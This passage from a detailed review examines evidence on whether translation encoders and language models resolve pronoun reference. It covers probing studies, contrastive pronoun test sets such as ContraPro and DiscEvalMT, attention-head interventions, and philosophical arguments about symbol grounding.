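and it answers "entailed" when $s$ is positive. To get the two matching cases right, it needs $\alpha + \beta + \gamma > 0$ and $-\alpha - \beta + \gamma > 0$. Adding these shows that $\gamma$ must be positive. To get the two mismatched cases right, it needs $\alpha - \beta + \gamma < 0$ and $-\alpha + \beta + \gamma < 0$, so $\gamma$ must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies all four. The twin sentences contain the four cases equally often, so the best that training can do is set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to zero. The classifier would then score 50% on an encoder with perfect information about the pronoun.

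The classifier could still have succeeded by ignoring the context. "Sara adopted Jill, Jill wanted a child" is odd whatever comes before it, because the person who adopts is usually the one who wants a child. If the encoder represented how plausible a sentence is, even a linear classifier could have used that. But the hypothesis contains no "she", so a high score obtained this way wouldn't have shown that the encoder links pronouns to antecedents. The test was therefore a poor measure of reference, whether the score was high or low.

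In an appendix, Poliak and colleagues partly answer the objection about comparing vectors. They built each sentence vector by taking the maximum of each dimension across the words. They then gave the classifier both vectors, their elementwise absolute difference and their elementwise product, and added a hidden layer of 500 units. The product supplies the term the linear classifier lacked, $rq$, which is 1 when the names match and −1 when they don't. Accuracy on pronouns was still between 49.8% and 50.1%.

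This richer classifier, though, had far too many weights to learn from the pronoun data. Its first layer alone has about 2 million, and the pronoun set has about 2,000 training problems, compared with 123,000 in the proto-role set. Training the proto-role classifier on 2,000 problems would have shown whether that number is enough to find anything, but the study doesn't report this.

Using one vector for the whole sentence is another weakness. With attention, a decoder can read the vector of every source word, so the encoder's last states don't need to contain everything. Information about who "she" refers to may stay at "she" or at the verb. Taking the highest value in each dimension across all the word vectors includes the other words but discards which word each value came from. Tenney and colleagues similarly argue that when a probe reads one vector for a whole sentence, it is hard to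 tell whether the information was at the relevant word or spread across other words.

### A network trained for the task also failed

The most informative comparison is with the inference network of White and colleagues. Its LSTM was trained on the inference task, whereas the translation encoders stayed frozen. It scored above 80% on proto-roles and paraphrases but only 49.5% on pronouns. Training it on more than half a million pairs based on image captions didn't help, and it then scored 48.8% on pronouns. White and colleagues checked 100 of the caption pairs and found none that required resolving a pronoun.

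The encoders' chance score is weaker evidence against them because the inference network also failed to learn the task from the same data. Rahman and Ng, who collected the twin sentences, built a system that got 73.1% of them right, so the problems are not hopeless. But their system ranked the two possible antecedents directly instead of judging pairs of sentences. That both the frozen encoders and the inference network failed suggests that the sentence-pair format and the small training set were at least partly responsible.

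Poliak and colleagues also trained classifiers on the pronoun problems and tested them on the paraphrases. The translation encoders scored between 46.8% and 55.9%, while the inference network scored 19.2%. This is very weak evidence that the encoders might treat a pronoun as a kind of paraphrase, although Poliak and colleagues consider it a hopeful sign. All four encoders did worse than a classifier that always answers "not entailed". Beating the inference network means little, because a score of 19.2% on a yes-or-no task shows that it was getting the answers mostly backwards.

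### How good is the result on proto-roles?

The claim that encoders handle proto-roles better than pronouns also depends on the proto-role score measuring what it appears to measure. All four encoders beat the baseline on only six of the 16 properties, listed in the table. The last column shows results for a network that was never given the context.

| Property of the participant | Commonest answer (%) | Average of the encoders (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
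|---|---|---|---|
| Was aware of being involved | 60.9 | 76.6 | 88.7 |
| Chose to be involved | 64.5 | 74.9 | 87.5 |
| Caused the event | 63.4 | 72.1 | 82.1 |
| Existed as a physical object | 65.9 | 72.4 | 88.0 |
| Was sentient | 75.5 | 80.7 | 94.4 |
| Existed before the event | 64.8 | 68.5 | 80.2 |

These are typical properties of whoever performs an action, and in English that participant is usually the grammatical subject. The classifiers did badly on properties that aren't associated with subjects. They averaged 64.1% on whether a participant existed during the event, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 84.7%. Poliak and colleagues acknowledge that the encoders may be capturing the syntax behind the roles and not the roles themselves, which would make the positive result another finding about grammar.

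The last column comes from *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* by Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), who trained a network on the hypotheses alone, without the contexts that were supposed to determine the answers. The network scored 86.6% on the whole proto-role test set, more than any of the translation encoders and more than the inference network that saw both sentences. Its figures for single properties come from a different portion of the data, where the frequencies of the most common answers are within about a point of those in the table.

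The noun alone is often enough to determine the answer. "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false, whatever the experts or the campaign did. The network made mistakes when the participant was "Some" or "Each side", which could refer to either kind of thing. On paraphrases it scored 61.1%, also higher than all the encoders, apparently because many of the wrong paraphrases were ungrammatical, like "That is the way the system creations". In a sample of hypotheses it classified correctly, 88% of those it accepted were grammatical, compared with only 20% of those it rejected.

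So a classifier could beat the proto-role baseline by identifying which nouns refer to people. This doesn't prove that the translation encoders' scores came from the same shortcut, because the hypothesis-only network used its own encoder, trained for the task. Giving the linear classifier only the translation encoder's vector for the hypothesis would test this more directly. *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation* (2018), which presented a later set of recast problems, did include a hypothesis-only baseline.

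The shortcut doesn't affect the pronoun problems, where the hypothesis-only network gave every item the same answer and scored 49.95%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues point out that these problems should have suited the network very well, because the hypothesis repeats the whole context and names the referent. But solving them also requires knowledge the network lacked, such as that adopters want children and bees want pollen.

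### Knowledge of the world and knowledge of who is who

In "Chris was running after John, because he stole his watch", "he" refers to John. If the sentence ends "because he wanted to talk to him", "he" refers to Chris. The names, their order and their grammatical roles are the same in both sentences, so a rule based on position or agreement gets one right and the other wrong. To get both right, a reader has to use knowledge about the world, such as the fact that people chase thieves.

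This makes success on such items impressive but failure hard to interpret. An encoder could fail because it doesn't represent who "he" refers to, or because it has never learned what people do when somebody steals a watch. A child who knows nothing about pollen might misread the pronoun in the sentence about the bee and the flower and still follow an ordinary story about a bee. The test contains no easier problems, such as sentences where number or gender identifies the antecedent, or where the subject is the obvious choice. The 50% result therefore doesn't show how the encoders handle most pronouns in ordinary text.

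Poliak and colleagues didn't find the result surprising, given how much common sense the problems need. They had trained three of their four encoders on United Nations documents, which probably contain little about adopting children or chasing thieves. Translating well does sometimes require using world knowledge to resolve a pronoun. In their example "The parent fed the child because she was hungry", a Spanish translation should call the child "la niña" (a girl), so the system needs to work out that "she" is the child. A system can translate "Sara adopted Jill, she wanted a child" without working out who "she" is, since both candidates are women.

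Other models also struggled with this pronoun data. In the Winograd-style test of Tenney and colleagues, which used the same data, only BERT-large made any progress. Language models later improved so much that a 2022 paper was titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, after the well-known set of problems that the twin sentences imitate. Translation systems may have lagged behind. When Emelin and Sennrich (2021) tested the output of newer systems on similar problems in *Wino-X*, the systems' accuracy was 49.6% to 51.1%, while people scored 84% to 88%.

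### Easier coreference in a translation encoder

CoVe, the translation encoder in Tenney and colleagues' comparison, is a two-layer LSTM trained on 7 million sentences, so it is fairly similar to the encoders in the inference study. However, the edge probe used only the vectors for two marked phrases, so it did not require compressing a sentence into a single vector.

| Task | Word vectors without context (F1) | CoVe (F1) | Share of the gap to 100 closed (%) |
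|---|---|---|---|
| Type of phrase | 56.1 | 81.6 | 58 |
| Grammatical relation | 75.0 | 83.6 | 34 |
| Coreference in ordinary text | 72.9 | 79.2 | 23 |
| Coreference in the twin sentences | 52.1 | 54.3 | 5 |

When every task uses the same type of probe and score, grammar is still ahead, but the encoder's use of context also makes it clearly better than its word vectors for telling which phrases corefer in ordinary text. The margin of error on that score is at most half a point. On the twin sentences, the encoder was close to chance, and its gain of 2.2 points is smaller than the margin of error of about three points. Poliak and colleagues had used problems like the twin sentences and left out ordinary coreference.

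This is only modest evidence that translation teaches an encoder about reference. The score for ordinary text doesn't separate the many easy pairs from those where two candidates agree equally well with the pronoun. Some of the gain could also come from the network's design rather than its training. In ELMo, training accounted for over 70% of the average improvement, but Tenney and colleagues didn't test an untrained version of CoVe.

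### Transformer encoders

Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most translation systems, but nobody seems to have published a comparable coreference probe of a Transformer translation encoder. The broad 2019 study by Belinkov and colleagues tested recurrent encoders, and its tasks included semantic relations, such as who receives whom, but not coreference.

The most closely related later work examines attention. *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution* (2018) reported that a system given context from outside the sentence learned to connect pronouns with their antecedents through attention, whereas an earlier study had found no such pattern in a recurrent system. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (2024), Mąka, Semerci and colleagues also changed the attention weights to test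 whether systems use this connection.

They looked for encoder heads that attend from an English pronoun to its English antecedent. They then set the attention weight on the antecedent to 0.01 or 0.99, kept the other words' weights in the same proportions to each other, and checked whether the system still preferred the correct German or French pronoun.

In OPUS-MT, a small English-to-German system with 48 encoder heads, only one head gave the antecedent a large attention weight. Lowering that weight made the system less accurate. In a version trained with up to three preceding sentences, raising it improved accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Another head gave the antecedent little weight, but raising that weight improved accuracy by up to 2 points. The encoder had apparently learned a useful link between pronoun and antecedent but didn't fully use it.

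NLLB-200, a larger multilingual system, gave a different result. One encoder head attended to the antecedent when the system translated into German, and several did when it translated into French, but changing their weights did not affect accuracy. Mąka and colleagues take this to mean that these heads have some other function, but other heads may instead have compensated for the change. In both systems, heads in the decoder had the largest effects.

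The OPUS-MT result is the best evidence that a Transformer translation encoder connects pronouns with their antecedents and that the system uses the connection, but it covers a fairly easy case. To choose among German "er", "sie" and "es", the system needs the grammatical gender of the German noun, and the head could help by passing on which noun "it" stands for. Gender gives no clue when the candidates are Sara and Jill. A fairer test of an encoder would use pronouns with two candidates that agree equally well, in contexts that make the answer clear without specialist knowledge, and would read the vectors of the individual words.

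## Do translation systems use the antecedent when they translate a pronoun?

Translation systems that can read the previous sentence often use it to choose the right gender for a pronoun. This doesn't by itself show that they encode reference, because a system can copy the gender of a nearby noun without working out what the pronoun refers to. One system from 2020 gave English "it" the right German gender 94% of the time when only one noun was available, but did about as well as guessing when it had to choose between two. Newer language models score much higher on the standard tests, but most of those tests don't distinguish choosing the right noun from copying the gender of a nearby one. All of these tests measure which translation a system prefers, so they can detect abilities that a probe of the encoder, like the one that scored at chance in 2018, might miss.

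### Sentences that force a choice

English uses "it" for a river, a bat or a curtain. In French, German and Russian, nouns have grammatical gender, and a pronoun has to match the gender of the noun it stands for. In German, "it" becomes "er" for a masculine noun, "sie" for a feminine one and "es" for a neuter one. The gender depends on the translated noun, so the English text alone may not determine the pronoun. French has two common words for "river", the feminine "rivière" and the masculine "fleuve". If the next sentence calls the river "it", the French pronoun has to match whichever word the translator chose.

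Someone who understands the text first works out which noun "it" refers to, then chooses a pronoun that matches the gender of that noun's translation. The first step requires reference, while the second requires only grammatical agreement. When the previous sentence has just one noun, a system can skip the first step, match the gender of that noun's translation and still be right. A correct pronoun is therefore good evidence of reference only if there are at least two possible antecedents and their translations differ in gender.

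### What training rewards

A system that translates one sentence at a time cannot determine the gender in "Is it locked?", so its best strategy is to guess the most common translation. In *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation*, Müller, Rios and colleagues (2018) counted how "it" was translated in their English–German training data and found 255,764 cases of "es", 64,446 of "sie" and 44,543 of "er". "Es" made up 70% of these, partly because German also uses it where "it" refers to nothing, as in "it is raining". A system that always chose "es" would be right in most of these cases without finding any antecedent.

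Even when a system can read the previous sentence, few of the words it has to predict depend on that sentence. Müller and colleagues suspect that this makes the signal too weak to train a separate context encoder well.

Russian gives a stronger training signal than German because more words depend on the pronoun's gender. "It was broken" is "on byl sloman" if the noun is masculine and "ona byla slomana" if it is feminine, so a wrong guess makes all three words wrong. In German, only the pronoun changes ("er war kaputt", "sie war kaputt"). *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, by Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues, argues that this is why ordinary training was enough to teach an English-to-Russian system to use context.

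### A system that attends to the antecedent

Voita and colleagues started with a standard transformer and added an encoder for the previous English sentence. In the last layer of the main encoder, each word attends both to its own sentence and to the previous one. Let $s_i$ be what word $i$ receives from its own sentence and $u_i$ what it receives from the previous one. The system combines them with a gate, $g_i$, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

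$$c_i = g_i \odot s_i + (1 - g_i) \odot u_i$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the vectors are multiplied element by element. If the gate is close to 1, the context has almost no effect on the word's representation. Information from the previous sentence can enter only through this attention layer, so the researchers knew where to look for it.

They trained the system on 2 million pairs of film and television subtitles and measured its translations with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's words and short phrases match a reference translation. Context raised the score from 29.5 to 30.1. When they gave the same system random sentences as context, it scored 29.7, so most of the gain depended on having the right previous sentence.

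The improvement was much larger for some pronouns. The table covers sentences where "it" referred to a noun in the previous sentence, grouped by the form of the pronoun in the Russian reference translation.

| Russian form of "it" | Gain in BLEU from context | BLEU with context | BLEU without context | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 4.8 | 26.6 | 21.8 | 2,403 |
| Plural | 4.3 | 22.5 | 18.2 | 1,141 |
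| Neuter | 1.9 | 24.0 | 22.1 | 862 |
| Masculine | 0.3 | 27.2 | 26.9 | 2,509 |

Without context, the system tended to translate "it" with a masculine pronoun, the most frequent choice, so adding context helped little where masculine was correct. The gains for feminine and plural pronouns show that the system was getting gender and number from the previous sentence. Most of the previous sentences had only one noun, though, so the gains don't show that the system chose among several.

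The attention weights provide better evidence on that question. Of all the common English words in the test set, "it" gave the most attention to words in the previous sentence. The researchers took sentences where the context had more than one noun and first compared the word that got the largest weight from "it" with the antecedent picked by CoreNLP, a standard coreference program. The two agreed in 58% of cases, only slightly more often than CoreNLP agreed with a rule that picks the last noun (52%).

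But CoreNLP makes mistakes, so they also asked people to mark the antecedent in 500 of these examples. In 79% of them, the annotators linked "it" to a noun in the previous sentence. On those examples, the attention weights picked out the right antecedent 72% of the time, compared with 77% for CoreNLP and 54% for choosing the last noun.

The system had never received coreference labels, yet its attention came within five points of CoreNLP, a program built for the task. The two often made different choices. Only the attention was right in 19% of cases, only CoreNLP was right in 24%, and both were wrong in just 4%.

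An 18-point lead over the last-noun rule is good evidence that the system did more than attend to the nearest noun. It may still have followed a somewhat better rule, such as taking the last noun that isn't a person, since "it" rarely refers to people. The study didn't test such rules. It also didn't change the attention weights to see whether the translation changed, although the restricted design makes it likely that the weights mattered.

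### A recurrent system without that attention

Bawden, Sennrich and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Discourse Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for the same pattern in recurrent English-to-French systems and found no increased attention between a translated pronoun and its antecedent. However, some of their systems did use the previous sentence to choose the pronoun.

Their test, now usually called DiscEvalMT, uses contrastive scoring. The system doesn't translate anything. It receives an English sentence $x$, the context $c$ and two finished translations that differ in the pronoun and any words that agree with it, and the researchers compute the probability it gives to each translation $y$:

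$$\log P(y \mid x, c) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x, c)$$

The system is right if the correct translation gets the higher probability.

One item has the context "Oh, I hate flies. Look, there's another one!" and the sentence "Don't worry, I'll kill it for you." It comes in four versions with the same English but different French contexts, which translate "flies" as "mouches" (flies, feminine), "moucherons" (midges, masculine), "araignées" (spiders, feminine) or "papillons" (butterflies, masculine). The last two are mistranslations, but the French pronoun for "it" still has to match them in gender. A system that ignores the French context will prefer the same pronoun all four times and get two right. The set has 50 such groups of four.

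| Input and output of the system | Correct pronoun (%) |
|---|---|
| Current English sentence only | 50.0 |
| Adds the previous English sentence through a second encoder | 50.0 |
| Adds the previous French sentence through a second encoder | 47.0–49.0 |
| Reads both English sentences as one text and writes both in French | 63.5 |
| Reads both with separate encoders and writes both in French | 72.5 |

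Only systems that had to translate both sentences into French clearly beat 50%. When such a system reaches the pronoun, its decoder has just processed "mouches" or "moucherons", and its recurrent state can carry the gender forward. Bawden and colleagues suggest that the attention weights show nothing because the decoder already has the information and doesn't need to get it from the English sentence.

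The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. In the Russian system, context could affect the translation only through attention, while the French systems had another route. The French result also shows the limits of attention weights, because a researcher who looked only at them would have missed a 22.5-point improvement in accuracy.

However, the improvement is weak evidence that the systems were finding antecedents. In the example about flies, the French context ends with "une autre" or "un autre" ("another one"), which already gives the gender. In another item, the context mentions only a river, so a system could get both items right by copying a nearby gender. The systems also still strongly favored masculine pronouns. The one that scored 63.5% was right on 92% of masculine singular pronouns, 50% of feminine singular ones and 28% of feminine plural ones.

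### A test with 12,000 pronouns

Two hundred handwritten items are too few to compare similar systems reliably, so Müller and colleagues built a much larger test, ContraPro, from English and German subtitles. They used software to find sentences where "it" corresponded to "er", "sie" or "es" and to trace each pronoun back to a noun. They kept 4,000 examples of each German pronoun. For each example, they created two wrong translations by replacing the pronoun and changing any possessives to match, so every version was grammatical on its own.

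One item is "It could get tangled in your hair", where "it" refers to a bat. The German for "bat", "Fledermaus", is feminine, so "Sie könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen" is correct and the versions with "Er" and "Es" are wrong. A system gets the item right if it gives the correct version the highest probability. Random guessing and always choosing "es" both score 33%.

Müller and colleagues point out that a correct choice shows only that the system ranks that translation above the alternatives, not that it would have produced it. The test also supplies a human translation of the previous sentence. In actual use, a system relies on its own translation, which may contain errors.

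| System | All (%) | "es" (%) | "er" (%) | "sie" (%) | Antecedent one sentence back (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, no context | 44 | 85 | 17 | 31 | 38 |
| Recurrent, best with context | 60 | 87 | 45 | 48 | 58 |
| Transformer, no context | 47 | 81 | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| Transformer, design of Voita and colleagues | 49 | 84 | 23 | 39 | 39 |

The best recurrent system had the same basic design as the 72.5% system for French. It beat the system without context by 16 points on pronouns but by only 1.2 BLEU on a standard set of news articles, so BLEU barely reflected the improvement.

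The last row is surprising because the design that had learned to find antecedents in Russian gained only two points in German. It improved more on antecedents in the same sentence (from 70% to 75%), where context isn't needed, than on antecedents one sentence back. Several things could explain the small gain. German training rewards the right pronoun less than Russian training does. The system saw only the previous English sentence, so it couldn't check which German noun the translator had used. The training data also lacked document boundaries, so some sentences came with the wrong context. The study doesn't establish which of these mattered, but the result suggests that a design that learns anaphora resolution in one language won't necessarily learn it in another.

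The recurrent system without context became more accurate as the antecedent got further away, from 38% at a distance of one sentence to 67% at more than three. Its input didn't include any of those antecedents, so the rise isn't evidence of long-range reference. The simpler explanation is that 75% of the most distant cases in the test required "es", the system's default.

Systems that take one previous sentence as context also improved on pronouns whose antecedents were two sentences back, outside their input. Müller and colleagues give the example "What's with the door?", followed by "It won't open" and "Is it locked?" The German for the second sentence begins with "Sie" because "Tür" ("door") is feminine. A system can translate the pronoun in the third sentence by repeating "sie", without access to the first sentence.

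Explicit training on coreference helps somewhat. *Contrastive Learning for Context-aware Neural Machine Translation Using Coreference Information* (2021) added a coreference-based training objective to two kinds of system trained on subtitles. Their ContraPro scores rose from 54.4% to 57.9% and from 57.3% to 60.5%. Ordinary training had evidently left some useful information unused, but the gains are too small to suggest that the lack of a coreference signal was the main problem.

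### Misleading the system with small changes

By 2020, a plain transformer could score 75.4% on ContraPro if it was trained on subtitles and read each sentence together with the previous one. In *ContraCAT*, Stojanovski, Krojer and colleagues (2020) asked whether such a system had learned to resolve pronouns or relied on rules of thumb. They first made small changes to the previous sentence that shouldn't affect what "it" refers to. Two of the changes could be applied to only some of the items, so the starting scores differ.

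| Change to the previous sentence | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Put "it is true:" at the start | 75.4 | 63.5 |
| Add "but he wasn't sure" at the end | 75.4 | 69.0 |
| Give the antecedent an owner, "Maria's" | 72.9 | 58.3 |
| Give the antecedent an owner, "my father's" | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| Replace the German antecedent with a synonym of another gender | 69.8 | 64.1 |

No reader would think that "it" now refers to Maria, but her name lowered the system's score by more than 14 points. Even so, every score in the table is well above those of a system without context, which got 46% on the whole test and 23% and 27% on the two smaller sets. Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that the system handles coreference in some way, but probably with fragile rules of thumb.

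One rule the system likely uses is to repeat a pronoun from the previous sentence. Adding "and it is true" lowered the score to 65.1%, while adding "and that is true" lowered it only to 70.4%. The first phrase adds an "it" to the English and presumably an "es" to the German, which could make the system more likely to choose "es".

German has two words for "curtain", the masculine "Vorhang" and the feminine "Gardine". In the synonym test, the researchers replaced one with the other and changed the correct pronoun to match. A system that had memorised a usual gender for English "curtain" would have gone wrong on most of these items. This one still got 64.1% right, so it must have been taking the gender from the German sentence. It therefore handled agreement, which is half of the task, fairly well.

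### Choosing between two nouns

Changes to existing sentences can show that a system is fragile but not which step in translating a pronoun goes wrong. Stojanovski and colleagues therefore wrote templates for short texts about animals, food and people, each designed to test one step. Whenever a text had two possible antecedents, the German translations of the two nouns differed in gender, so the pronoun in the system's output showed which noun it had picked.

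In the table, the last column is for the same system after additional training, which the researchers designed to weaken its preference for "es".

| Step | Example | No context (%) | With context (%) | After extra training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a single noun | I saw a cat. It was big. | 23 | 94 | 94 |
| Ruling out people | The cat and the actor were hungry. However, it was hungrier. | 44 | 44 | 71 |
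| Using repeated words | The cat ate the apple and the dog drank the water. It ate the apple quickly. | 33 | 47 | 51 |
| Using world knowledge | The cat ate the cookie. It was hungry. | 32 | 56 | 54 |
| "It" refers to nothing | The cat ate the sausage. It was raining. | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| "It" refers to an event | The cat ate the carrot. It came as a surprise. | 100 | 96 | 46 |

When the pronoun had only one noun to refer to, the system chose the right gender 94% of the time across 2,051 nouns. It had learned the nouns' genders and could carry them into the next sentence. When it had to choose between the cat and the cookie, it was right 56% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

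The other results show that it relied on a default pronoun and on the positions of the nouns instead. In the items with a person and an animal, it chose "es" every time, which was right only when the animal's name was neuter. The same default would be enough to produce its perfect score on "It was raining". When the second sentence repeated a verb from the first, it was right 64% of the time if the verb came from the first clause and 39% if it came from the second, so it mostly favoured one position regardless of the verb. In texts like "The cat ate the egg. It was big", where either noun could be the antecedent, it chose the egg, the nearer noun, 72% of the time.

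The extra training makes it possible to check whether the default to "es" hides an ability to choose between nouns. The researchers collected sentences with an "it" whose antecedent was in neither the current nor the previous sentence, and trained the system on each one with all three German pronouns. This taught it to treat all three genders as equally likely when no antecedent is visible. In texts that offered only a verb, such as "Wow! She found it", its use of "es" fell from 91.5% to 28.8%.

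Its ContraPro score rose from 75.4% to 85.3%, but it got almost no better at finding the antecedent. With the default largely gone, it was still right only 51% of the time when it had to use repeated words to choose between nouns, and 54% when it had to use world knowledge. The training also halved its score on events, probably because some of the training examples wrongly used "er" and "sie" for events. On the items suitable for the synonym test, it now scored 93% with the original noun, but replacing the noun lowered the score to 67%.

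This is the strongest evidence that a system can do well on ContraPro mostly by copying gender. Neither Müller and colleagues nor Stojanovski and colleagues report how often the gender of the nearest German noun gives the right answer on ContraPro itself, which would make the evidence even stronger.

The near-chance scores also call for some caution, because the templates are stiff and repetitive, and the system had learned from film dialogue, which rarely contains sentences like those about a cat and a dog eating and drinking. Ordinary dialogue offers clues that the templates remove, such as which thing the speakers have been talking about. The Russian system, whose attention found the right antecedent in 72% of cases with several nouns, could have learned to use such clues and still fail on the templates. A system that relies on these clues has learned something about which nouns are likely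 antecedents, but it can't work out the right one without them.

### Language models as translators

General language models have since taken over much of machine translation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis, 2025) tested 12 of them on DiscEvalMT, where earlier systems had reached 82% or 83% on the pronoun items. The researchers used half of the 200 items to develop their prompts and the other half for the final test. Each prompt asked the model which of two translations was correct, and one version also told it to reason step by step.

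| Model | Plain prompt, development half / test half (%) | Step-by-step prompt, development half / test half (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84 / 90 | 88 / 97 |
| GPT-4 | 88 / 94 | 78 / 88 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 78 / 90 | 82 / 87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion parameters) | 69 / 81 | 74 / 81 |

GPT-4o's 97% is the best result, but the test half seems to have been easier, since all four models did better on it with either prompt. Over both halves, GPT-4o with reasoning averages between 92% and 93%. Each half has only 100 items, so differences of a few points between models mean little. Reasoning made GPT-4 worse.

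One step of the reasoning prompt told the model to find what the pronoun refers to in the first English sentence. A high score with this prompt shows that GPT-4o can find an antecedent when told to look for one, but not that it does so when simply asked for a translation. The plain prompt, which gave 90%, is closer to that situation, though even there the model was comparing two finished translations. Copying a nearby gender is also still often enough to get an item right, and the models may have seen the test set in training, since it has been public for years.

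Ataee and colleagues also tested NLLB-200, a dedicated translation system with 600 million parameters, which scored 64% on the test half. They used a different procedure for it, in which the system translated the second sentence itself and the researchers counted whichever of the two given translations was closer to its output. The two options differ by little more than a pronoun, so if the system phrased the sentence another way, incidental similarities in wording could decide the result. The gap between 64% and 97% therefore overstates the difference in how well the two models handle pronouns, by an unknown amount.

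*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models, all small by current standards, on ContraPro with five previous sentences as context. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters scored 73.4%, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion scored 69.9%. EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, scored 84.8% with 1.7 billion parameters and 87.8% with 9 billion, slightly better than the 2020 system after its extra training. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Stojanovski and colleagues had removed the films used in ContraPro from their training data, while the language models may have learned from some of the same subtitles.

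Neither of the two recent studies used the cat-and-cookie templates, so their scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right noun. Much larger models probably could solve the templates, since language models now do well on English problems that require world knowledge to resolve a pronoun.

### Heads that attend and heads that matter

Mąka and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which attention heads these models use for such decisions. They distinguish three things people may mean when they say that a head links a pronoun to its antecedent. The head may give the antecedent a large weight. The model may depend on the head, so that accuracy falls when researchers reduce that weight to 0.01. Or a stronger link may improve the model's performance, so that accuracy rises when they increase the weight to 0.99.

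Testing every head this way is slow. For the larger EuroLLM on ContraPro alone, it would have taken 5,824 hours on a single graphics processor. The researchers instead calculated how a slight change in each attention weight would affect the model's preference for the correct pronoun, then ran the full test only on the most promising 3% of combinations of a head and a pair of words. Among the combinations they had tested exhaustively, this shortcut found nearly all the ones that mattered.

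A head's average attention was a poor guide to its effect on accuracy. One head in the smaller EuroLLM model attends strongly from the English pronoun to its English antecedent, but strengthening that attention didn't improve accuracy. Another attends strongly from the position where the German pronoun is about to appear to the English "it". The researchers set its attention weight to values from 0.01 to 0.99, and none changed accuracy significantly. They suspect the model can do without this head because other heads do the same job. The same group's 2024 study found similarly unresponsive heads in NLLB-200.

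Other heads did have an effect. With one previous sentence as context, the smaller EuroLLM model scored 83.1%. When the researchers made one head attend almost entirely to the German antecedent just before the model chose the pronoun, accuracy rose by 3.0 points. They then trained that head to attend more to the antecedent without intervention, which raised accuracy by 2.3 points with almost no effect on general translation quality.

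In the first of these experiments, the researchers directed the head's attention to the antecedents marked in the test set, so the model only had to use their gender. The improvement shows that on some items the model could use the antecedent's gender but hadn't found the antecedent or hadn't given it enough weight. The 2020 templates had revealed the same weakness in an older system. This weakness accounts for at least some of EuroLLM's remaining errors, but the gain was only three points, so most of them remain unexplained.

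## Does linking mentions amount to referring to things in the world?

Linking mentions correctly isn't enough to make a model's words refer to things in the world, since a model could link "She" to "Maria" just as correctly if Maria were a character in a novel. Whether "Maria" refers to a real woman depends on how the model is connected to the world. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what kind of connection reference needs, and therefore about whether probes can provide evidence of it.

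### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) considers programs that manipulate symbols purely by their shape. People can interpret the symbols as about horses or bank accounts, but Harnad calls this interpretation "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compares the program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every word leads only to other words, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for.

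Harnad's solution was to ground some words in perception. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn from a definition that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first zebra they see. Most words can get their meaning from other words this way, as long as perception grounds some of them directly. In a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad estimates that at least around 1,000 words must be grounded directly to define the rest of a dictionary. In 1990 he had suggested that neural networks could connect words to perception by learning to sort sensory input into categories. Language models are neural networks too, but those trained only on text get no sensory input, so he thinks the problem still applies to them.

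Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned the problem into a claim about learning. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents that people use them to convey. A system trained only on form is given the expressions but never the intents. Bender and Koller argue that it therefore can't learn which expressions go with which intents, however much text it receives.

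In their best-known example, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one person's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only reuse an old reply such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it can't help. It has never seen a coconut or a stick and couldn't pick one out from a row of objects.

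The octopus example combines two claims. The first, that a system trained only on form would eventually reveal its lack of understanding, has held up poorly. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear message, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" They also argued that no pure language model could work out three plus five, but language models have since learned to do such sums, including models trained only to predict text. The second claim is that the octopus can't connect the word "coconut" to actual coconuts. Better prediction doesn't refute this claim, because the example already assumes that the octopus predicts very well.

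### Meaning as relations between concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that reference determines meaning. "Justice" is meaningful although nobody can point to it, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exist. Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to a set of objects. A stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online, and people who know the word have never considered most of these possibilities.

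People do know roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter. According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in its relations to concepts such as payment and delivery. A model can learn many of these relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text. The octopus may know a good deal about coconuts without knowing what one looks like. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role.

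They cite evidence that models trained on text recover much of the geometry of colour, representing similar colours with similar vectors. They also cite the study that read the contents of beakers from hidden states, but this support is weaker than they suggest because the probe succeeded almost entirely on easy cases.

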